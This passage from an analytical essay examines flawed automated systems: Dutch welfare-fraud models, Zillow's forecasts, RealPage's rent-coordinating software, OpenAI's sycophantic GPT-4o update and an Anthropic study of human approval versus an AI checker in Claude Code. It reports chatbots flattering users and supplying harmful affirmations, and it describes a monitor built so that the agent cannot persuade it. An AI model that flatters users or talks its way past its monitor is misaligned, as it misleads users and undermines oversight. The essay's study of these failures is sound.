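The comparison is unfair to the tax authority in one respect, because stopping a pilot is much easier than stopping a programme that serves more than half a million households. It may also make Amsterdam look better than it should, since Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers and the city lost very little by giving it up. Nobody knows whether Groot Wassink would have stopped a biased model that saved €2.4 million a year.

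Rotterdam may be a better match for the tax authority, because it was already using a model to look for welfare fraud. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists ran such a test and found bias against groups including women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch. The city eventually suspended the system. As in the American hospital, outsiders with access to the data found the flaw, and people with formal authority then acted on it.

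The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's trial run without consequences shows that people can detect some of it earlier. But the corrected model looked fair on past applications and biased on new ones, so the city would have had to keep measuring the model's bias for as long as it used it.

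Stopping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. The city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals too often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

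## Zillow and RealPage: two housing algorithms under competition

Unlike the Dutch tax authority that handled parents' childcare claims, companies have competitors, and optimists expect a business that relies on flawed software to lose out to them. Two American housing systems test this expectation. Zillow, a property website, used price forecasts to buy homes. It lost hundreds of millions of dollars and closed its home-buying business about two weeks after it stopped making new offers. RealPage, a software company that by its own estimate controlled at least 80% of its market, recommended rents to landlords who should have been competing with each other.

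### Houses that Zillow bought for too much

The business, Zillow Offers, bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. Each offer depended on a forecast of what the home would sell for a few months later. If Zillow expected to resell a home for $400,000 and to spend $30,000 on repairs and other costs, it could pay up to $370,000 without losing money. If it paid that much and the home sold for only $370,000, it lost $30,000.

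A company that buys homes based on price forecasts can lose money even when the forecasts are right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and Zillow's software values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. The first owner rejects the low offer, and the second accepts the high one. The errors average out to zero, but Zillow buys only the home it overpaid for.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. The write-down equals about $31,000 for every home it bought that quarter. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers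 Program* reports that the home-buying segment lost a total of $421 million before tax in the third quarter.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Zillow at first blamed a labour shortage. On 1 November, Bloomberg reported that the company was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

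Zillow's managers could see that the forecasts were wrong without understanding them. Homebuyers don't care about the software's estimates, so resale prices gave the company an independent check on the forecasts within months, and the losses appeared in its own accounts. Competition had little to do with this, since a company with no rivals would also lose $20,000 if it paid $420,000 for a $400,000 home.

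This was a fairly easy test for the optimists because the software's objective, to find homes that Zillow could resell at a profit, was what the company wanted. Its predictions were bad, and Zillow closed the business rather than fix them. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company's explanation that the business could make steady profits only on a large scale, which would take too much capital and make earnings too volatile. The case shows that a company will abandon a flawed system that loses it money, even if it can't fix the flaw.

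### How RealPage's software recommended a rent

The fullest account of RealPage's software is the amended complaint in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). Its claims are allegations, and RealPage later settled the federal case without a fine or a finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). But much of the complaint quotes documents from RealPage and its clients.

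Two of RealPage's programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, pooled data from competing landlords. Every night the landlords' systems sent RealPage the rent of each flat after discounts, the length and status of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Renters could see almost none of this. The two programs priced about 3 million flats, but RealPage could draw on data from more than 16 million, because landlords who used its other products had agreed to share theirs too.

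AI Revenue Management then forecast how many flats in a building would fall vacant and how many people would apply for them. If the building was letting flats faster or more slowly than forecast, the program recommended a new rent. It used rivals' leases to estimate how many renters the building would lose at each price, and to find the lowest and highest rents for comparable flats nearby. It never recommended a rent below the lowest, though it could recommend one above the highest. Even when a building had the right number of applicants, the program recommended an increase if rivals' rents had gone up.

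Its objective was revenue. Landlords who used RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of by how many flats were occupied. The choice matters because a landlord can sometimes earn more by leaving flats empty, especially if other landlords do the same. Suppose that two neighbouring buildings have 100 flats each:

| Monthly rent | Flats let in A | Flats let in B | A's income | B's income |
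| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $1,500 | 96 | 96 | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| A charges $1,600, B charges $1,500 | 85 | 100 | $136,000 | $150,000 |
| Both charge $1,600 | 92 | 92 | $147,200 | $147,200 |

If the landlords decide separately, the rent stays at $1,500, because whoever raises it alone loses tenants to the building next door. If each can count on the other to follow, both charge $1,600 and each earns $3,200 more a month. Eight more flats sit empty and the remaining 184 tenants pay an extra $18,400 a month between them, but each landlord sees only the higher revenue.

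The government argues that RealPage's software let landlords count on each other in this way. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used it, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

### The right to refuse a recommendation

Property managers had formal authority over every rent. Each morning a manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept many recommendations at once, but had to write a separate business reason for each one she refused. A RealPage adviser who disagreed with a refusal could take the matter to the manager's boss.

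The software could also accept its own recommendations. By default, this feature approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent of $1,500 could rise to $1,620 in a week without anybody looking at it. According to internal training material, the aim was to build enough trust that clients would let the feature run with very wide limits. Advisers learned to suggest that landlords who didn't want the feature switch it on with a limit of zero. It would approve no changes at that setting, but the landlord would then only have to decide how far to widen the limits.

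RealPage and its critics disagree about how often landlords followed its recommendations. The company says they did less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. Renters alleged 80% to 90% in the Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint* (2023). The Justice Department's figures suggest that the answer depends largely on how acceptance is defined. From January 2017 to June 2023, 40% to 50% of new rents were within 1% of the recommendation, which is RealPage's definition of acceptance. Nearly 60% were within 2.5%, and more than 85% were within 5%.

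The wider ranges may exaggerate the software's influence. If recommendations seldom moved by more than 5% in a day, a manager who ignored them and kept yesterday's rent would usually still fall within the range. But the narrow definition leaves out some of the software's influence, because the software charged extra for leases ending when many other flats were due to become vacant, even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

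Refusals matter because competition between landlords should work against coordinated rents. In the example, a landlord earns most by going back to $1,500 while the other stays at $1,600. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) explains that landlords can sustain rents above the competitive level when overriding the software is costly.

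According to the complaint, RealPage also built in "guardrails" that discouraged rent cuts. One was the minimum rent based on competitors' leases. Another, called revenue protection, aimed to let fewer flats when demand was weak instead of lowering the rent, and clients couldn't switch it off. A third recommended the recent average rent whenever the best rent for that day would bring in less than the day before. In June 2023 a landlord with many empty flats in the busy summer season told RealPage that "something in your model is broken". RealPage explained that, by the model's estimate, letting fewer flats at higher rents would earn more.

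### What coordination cost tenants

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that RealPage's software cost renters an average of $70 a month in the buildings that used it, or $3.8 billion in 2023. The council called this a likely lower bound. To see how the estimate works, start with the standard formula for the rent that brings a landlord the most profit:

p = cε / (ε − 1)

Here c is the cost of renting out one more flat, and ε, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage of renters a landlord loses when the rent rises by 1%. A building that raises its rent alone loses many renters to its neighbours, so its ε is higher than that of a group of buildings that raise rents together. If c is $1,000, the rent is $1,500 when ε is 3 and $1,571 when ε is 2.75.

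For each metropolitan area, the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) estimates the elasticity for all the flats that used the same program, then compares coordinated rents with those that independent landlords would charge. The calculation shows how much coordination would cost, but it assumes that landlords who used the same program did coordinate.

RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). The Associated Press reports that, according to the company, landlords use its software for fewer than 10% of rental units and a housing shortage is what drives up rents. The council agrees that the shortage is the root cause of high housing costs. A RealPage lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had lowered rents and reduced vacancies.

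Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tested whether landlords were coordinating. As more landlords in an area adopted pricing software, those who used it charged higher rents and had more empty flats. For landlords who used the same algorithm, a model in which they maximised their joint profits fitted the data better than one in which they competed, but this wasn't true across users of different algorithms. That pattern is hard to explain if the software only made each landlord better at judging demand. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the cost at $53 a month for each of more than 4.2 million flats, or about $2.7 billion a year, and warn that their result is not forensic evidence of collusion.

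### German petrol stations with and without rivals

It is hard to isolate the effect of pricing software on rents, because landlords who buy it may differ from those who don't, and rents also rise for many other reasons. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem by studying petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Some stations had a local monopoly, so the researchers could see what the software did where there was no competition for it to weaken.

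The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available. But a station might adopt the software because local business was already changing, and that change would also affect its margin (its selling price minus its costs). The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at a single station.

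Margins increased only at stations with competitors. In the 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated an average increase of 9% at these stations. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre before, a 28% increase would add about €1.12 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank, before tax.

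If the software had only cut costs or predicted demand better, monopoly stations should have benefited too. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition, although the researchers inferred adoption from prices and couldn't inspect the software. It also gives a reason to doubt that competition will remove such software, because two stations in a town earn more when both adopt it, and neither has an obvious reason to stop.

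### Lawsuits, settlements and new laws

People in the rental industry noticed the problem with RealPage's software long before the public did. One potential client told the company he had always liked how its algorithm used other subscribers' private data, which he called "classic price fixing". In a 2018 training document, RealPage warned clients of its third program, Lease Rent Options, that updating their rents from competitors' data could be illegal collusion. Tenants couldn't see what they would have paid if landlords had competed, so they faced much the same difficulty as buyers of credence goods.

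ProPublica published an investigation in 2022, at least five years after landlords began following RealPage's recommendations. Renters then filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the government added six landlords to the suit in January 2025.

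RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement the following May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the terms described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must set their own limits for automatically accepting RealPage's recommendations, and RealPage may not obstruct them from refusing. Any limits on rent changes must treat increases and decreases alike. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

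The settlement leaves revenue as the software's objective. The settlement may still be enough, since two landlords who maximise revenue separately still charge $1,500 in the example. But software can follow a rival's prices without private data when those prices are published, as they are at German petrol stations, and the settlement allows RealPage to use public data. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) said the settlement gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing".

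Renters will get money from the class action. In the first large agreement, 26 companies offered more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest US landlord (Rico, 2025). On 15 October 2026 the court approved settlements with 41 defendants totaling $359,925,000, according to Robins Kaplan, one of the renters' law firms (*RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*). By the White House estimate, the software cost renters this much every 35 days, and the settlements cover about seven years. A landlord who expected such a penalty would have had little financial reason to give up the software.

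The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants, and the class action continues against other companies. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right. RealPage argues that its federal settlement also resolves the states' claims, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge in the District of Columbia's separate case has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

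New York and California also changed their laws in October 2025. New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices between owners, and California amended its antitrust law to cover shared pricing algorithms in any industry.

### Who pays for the flaw

Let g be what a flaw earns the companies that use the software, c_own what it costs them, and c_others what it costs everybody else. Competition tends to remove the flaw if c_own is greater than g. But the flaw does more harm than good whenever c_own + c_others is greater than g, so competition will tend to preserve a harmful flaw if

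c_own < g < c_own + c_others

When Zillow overpaid for a home, it bore the whole loss and the seller gained. In the example of the two buildings, the higher rent empties eight flats, which costs the landlords $12,000 a month, but it brings in an extra $18,400 from the remaining tenants. The landlords gain $6,400 a month only because those tenants pay more. A flaw can also persist because customers enjoy it, as some people enjoy a chatbot that flatters them.

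Competition between software companies helped spread RealPage's approach. The landlord Willow Bridge compared AI Revenue Management with a rival product that cost about half as much and recommended rents well, but lacked RealPage's market data. Willow Bridge steered the owners of its buildings towards RealPage. Another landlord said it gave her "chills" to think how disadvantaged her company would be if others used YieldStar and it didn't. A software company that refused to pool private data would have had a worse product, at least until the courts intervened.

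Landlords could argue that the software's objective was flawed only from the public's point of view, since they wanted more revenue and the software provided it. This is largely true, and it makes RealPage a weaker example of people losing control of a system than the hospital score, which worked against the hospitals' own aim of finding the sickest patients. Better information would not have led most landlords to correct the software. Tenants and public officials had a reason to correct it, but tenants had no authority over it, and officials had to learn what it did before they could act.

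But landlords didn't always get what they wanted either. According to the government, the guardrails could keep a rent from falling even when the model had calculated that a cut would be better for that landlord. The client who complained in June 2023 noticed this because he could see that his flats were empty, while tenants in a full building had no such evidence that their rent was too high.

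## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

People who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may never complain about it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened, first briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

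Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tends to agree with users, praise them or take their side more than it should. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already discouraged this. But training had also rewarded the model for pleasing users, and OpenAI's measures indicated that users were pleased.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI improves models like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

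The combined model did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. For their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

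OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that staff opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. If so, people inside the company had found the flaw before the model's public release.

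The testers had only their impressions as evidence against the favourable numbers. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers chose to launch the model, which users liked, even though a few experts felt uneasy about it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

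By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Staff met that day to look for the cause, and concluded they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users had liked.

### How a thumbs-up produces flattery

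A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may give one for a correct answer or a pleasant one. OpenAI believes the April changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how sudden the effect can be. Suppose that someone asks whether to put his savings into the cereal café. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and a flattering one 0.7. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid answers and 80% of flattering ones. If q is quality, a is the share of thumbs-up and w is the weight on users' approval, the total reward is

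R = (1 − w)q + wa

When w = 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.72. Raising w to 0.4 changes these scores to 0.72 and 0.74, so the flattering answer scores higher.

Training can turn a small margin into a large change in behaviour. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up with

odds of flattery = e^((R_flattering − R_candid) / β)

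where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting behaviour. If β is 0.01, the model flatters about 2% of the time when w is 0.2 and 88% of the time when w is 0.4. An A/B test between the two versions would show thumbs-up rising from 60% to 78%, while average quality fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

OpenAI's real A/B test had the same weakness, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of approval the company had trained the model to win. The testers' impressions were much closer to an independent measure.

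People's taste for flattery may be weaker than this example suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right. These results weaken the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter because they always like being agreed with.

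The detailed results are less reassuring for ChatGPT. When the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection built to represent diverse values across five countries. The Chatbot Arena figure is probably the better guide to ChatGPT, because users of both rate answers to their own questions.

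### New checks before a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said some users could try new versions early and comment on them, and that it would announce even subtle updates.

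OpenAI's promise to let testers' judgement block a launch addresses the decision that went wrong, but it will help only if managers keep it when a popular model is ready and a competitor has just released one. OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but some people can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that always tells them they are right.

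### The version that came back

The model that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, had been released in late March and was sycophantic too. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The company adjusted the system prompt, but later acknowledged that such instructions have less effect than changes in training.

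OpenAI withdrew HH about three days after its full release but kept GG and its successors as the default until August. HH was embarrassing and easy to replace, while replacing GG would have meant giving up something the company wanted. Differences in formal authority or ignorance of the problem don't easily explain the delay, since OpenAI had authority over both and Altman had named the problem.

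Some of the harm was also hard to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often flattery was the cause, and OpenAI was poorly placed to find out because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

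An A/B test would be very unlikely to reveal such cases. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Some of the seven might love the new version, and even if all of them hated it, their votes would barely change the average.

OpenAI changed the training objective for GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

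These figures come from OpenAI, which trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, so an outside check is valuable. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used an AI model to play users in 20-turn conversations. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, report that overt praise or sycophancy in ChatGPT fell from an average of 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. OpenAI's repair therefore corrected the objective, at least for this obvious kind of flattery, and took a little over three months.

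Some users then complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. A forum post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" with touches such as "Good question". OpenAI also said that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy, which it had no test for in April. But in October ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

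### People prefer the answers that mislead them

Users could laugh at the cereal café because they knew it was a bad idea. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines a subtler kind of flattery, in which a chatbot sides with people who ask it for advice on a quarrel. The first version of the paper reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405.

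The researchers first gave 11 models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

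In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an answer that either supported them or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a supportive or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. People who talked to it rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

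Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more, and were 13% more likely to want to return for similar advice. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that an answer came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. They therefore show that flattery does harm compared with criticism, but not that people would have been better off without a chatbot. They do show why user ratings can't detect this flaw. The person most harmed by a flattering answer may be the friend or sister who never gets an apology, and she can't rate the answer.

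### Whether chatbots flatter less in 2026

GPT-5 flattered less than GPT-4o, but chatbots in general do not seem to have improved much. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the main consumer models of September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that Stanford researchers found nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

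Most studies may also be measuring the wrong product. Researchers usually reach models through an API, a connection for software developers, while the public uses apps with their own instructions and features. Klem and Peters gave four models the same Reddit conflicts through both the API and the apps. They counted answers that validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's description of events or sided with whoever was asking.

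| Model | Sycophantic answers in the app | Sycophantic answers through the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Some of these answers may just be polite, since a good adviser can also soften criticism. The figures also can't show whether flattery has risen since 2025, because earlier studies used different measures. But for three of these four models, a company or regulator that tested only through the API would underestimate how much flattery the public gets.

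Personal information can make flattery worse. In 2025 OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes increased flattery, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Flattering advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to say which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or share money, and then to decide. An ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, although 62% of the arguments it offered supported the user's leaning. It also made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen, as it would if flattery pushed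 people further in the direction they already favoured.

This is probably because people learn from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments, and discount the flattery they expect. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, the gap no longer narrowed, but it didn't widen either. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and enjoyable.

This result may differ from that of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred flattery, because the two studies made different comparisons. Theirs compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that criticised the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an even more flattering one. People may like about as much flattery as chatbots already give them. If so, companies that compete for users would have little reason to change that level, which would fit the flat trend since 2024.

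### Reversed in days, but only in part

Optimists see the handling of the April update as a success. A flaw in a product with hundreds of millions of users became known over a weekend, and OpenAI withdrew the update, published its mistakes and later trained a less flattering model. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that even the remaining flattery often does less harm than experts expect. Outside authorities can also investigate. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the attorneys general of 42 US states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention.

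Pessimists would reply that the public caught HH because its answers were ridiculous. Anyone could recognise praise for soggy cereal as flattery and share a screenshot of it. Flattery is harder to notice when a chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel, because the user thinks he is getting good advice and rates it highly. If HH had been only a little more flattering than GG, it would probably have passed the same A/B test and stayed in use.

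The two cases differ mainly in who had a reason to complain, so the speed of the rollback is weak evidence that companies will correct milder flattery. But companies could look for flattery before every launch, without waiting for complaints, by using a test from Klem and Peters that doesn't depend on users' approval. The test describes each conflict once from each side and counts how often the chatbot tells both people that they are not in the wrong. If the forum's verdict is right, at least one of those two answers must be mistaken. ChatGPT failed this test 24 percentage points more often in its app than through the API.

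## Human approval: an experiment with 1,053 testers and the laws that require sign-off

ChatGPT's users rate an answer after reading it. Programs that let an AI model act on a computer often ask for a person's approval before the model acts, and many laws likewise give a person the right to refuse a decision before it takes effect. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people in this position notice something they should refuse.

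### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's Claude models write software and run commands on a user's computer, for example to install a package or delete a folder. For a long time, the program by default showed the user each of these commands and waited for a yes or no.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company tested human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

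Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system checks the first one's proposed actions. The checker blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
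| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the checker caught, but only 5% of those it missed. They therefore helped least where a second opinion was most needed, probably because the commands that passed the checker also looked harmless to people.

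Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

The swapped command was a planted error of the kind that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, the approval rates of a reviewer who caught every dangerous command and one who caught none would differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so nobody could tell them apart without a test like Anthropic's.

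### What the experiment leaves open

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and a developer whose own project is at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the checker and benefits when customers let Claude work longer without interruption. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more software changes. Its evidence from real use agrees with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users who choose auto mode may give Claude different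 work.

The experiment's most important limit is that it tested dangerous commands, which are much easier to recognise than flawed objectives. A tester who reads a command to delete a company's database has all the information she needs to refuse it, but a timetable without a hospital stop looks ordinary to the councillor who reads it. The experiment doesn't measure how often people would catch that kind of flaw, and its result gives little reason for optimism, since the councillor has less information than the tester.

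### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. The same people who approve almost every command evidently still use their right to refuse when deciding what the program should do.

Users might judge a plan better than a single command. They usually see the plan before a long series of commands, while they are still paying attention. The plan also concerns their own wishes, which they know better than the program does. A single command may be hard to judge even for a developer who reads every word of it.

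The 39% shows that people refuse plans, but not that they refuse the right ones, because nobody planted flaws in the plans and counted how many users found them. Some users may have changed their minds, and plans may need correction more often than commands do. An agent can also do bad work from a good plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

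Even so, an organisation whose staff have little time for review should probably have them review plans and aims. Councillors who had to approve 400 changes to bus stops one at a time would soon approve them all. They could easily reject a one-page plan to drop every stop where boarding takes more than a minute. But the plan might contain only a promise of a more punctual network, with no mention of dropping stops.

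Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. If each councillor first listed ten places that the buses must serve, several would write down the hospital and then notice that it was missing. This would take a few minutes and no knowledge of scheduling. It would work only for flaws that affect something the councillors already care about, such as a missing hospital stop.

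### An AI checker in place of the approver

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had already written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. For these users, the checker adds protection they didn't have.

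Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the checker, which reads the user's messages and the commands Claude tries to run. It doesn't read Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter checks each command first, and a slower one reasons about any the first one flags.

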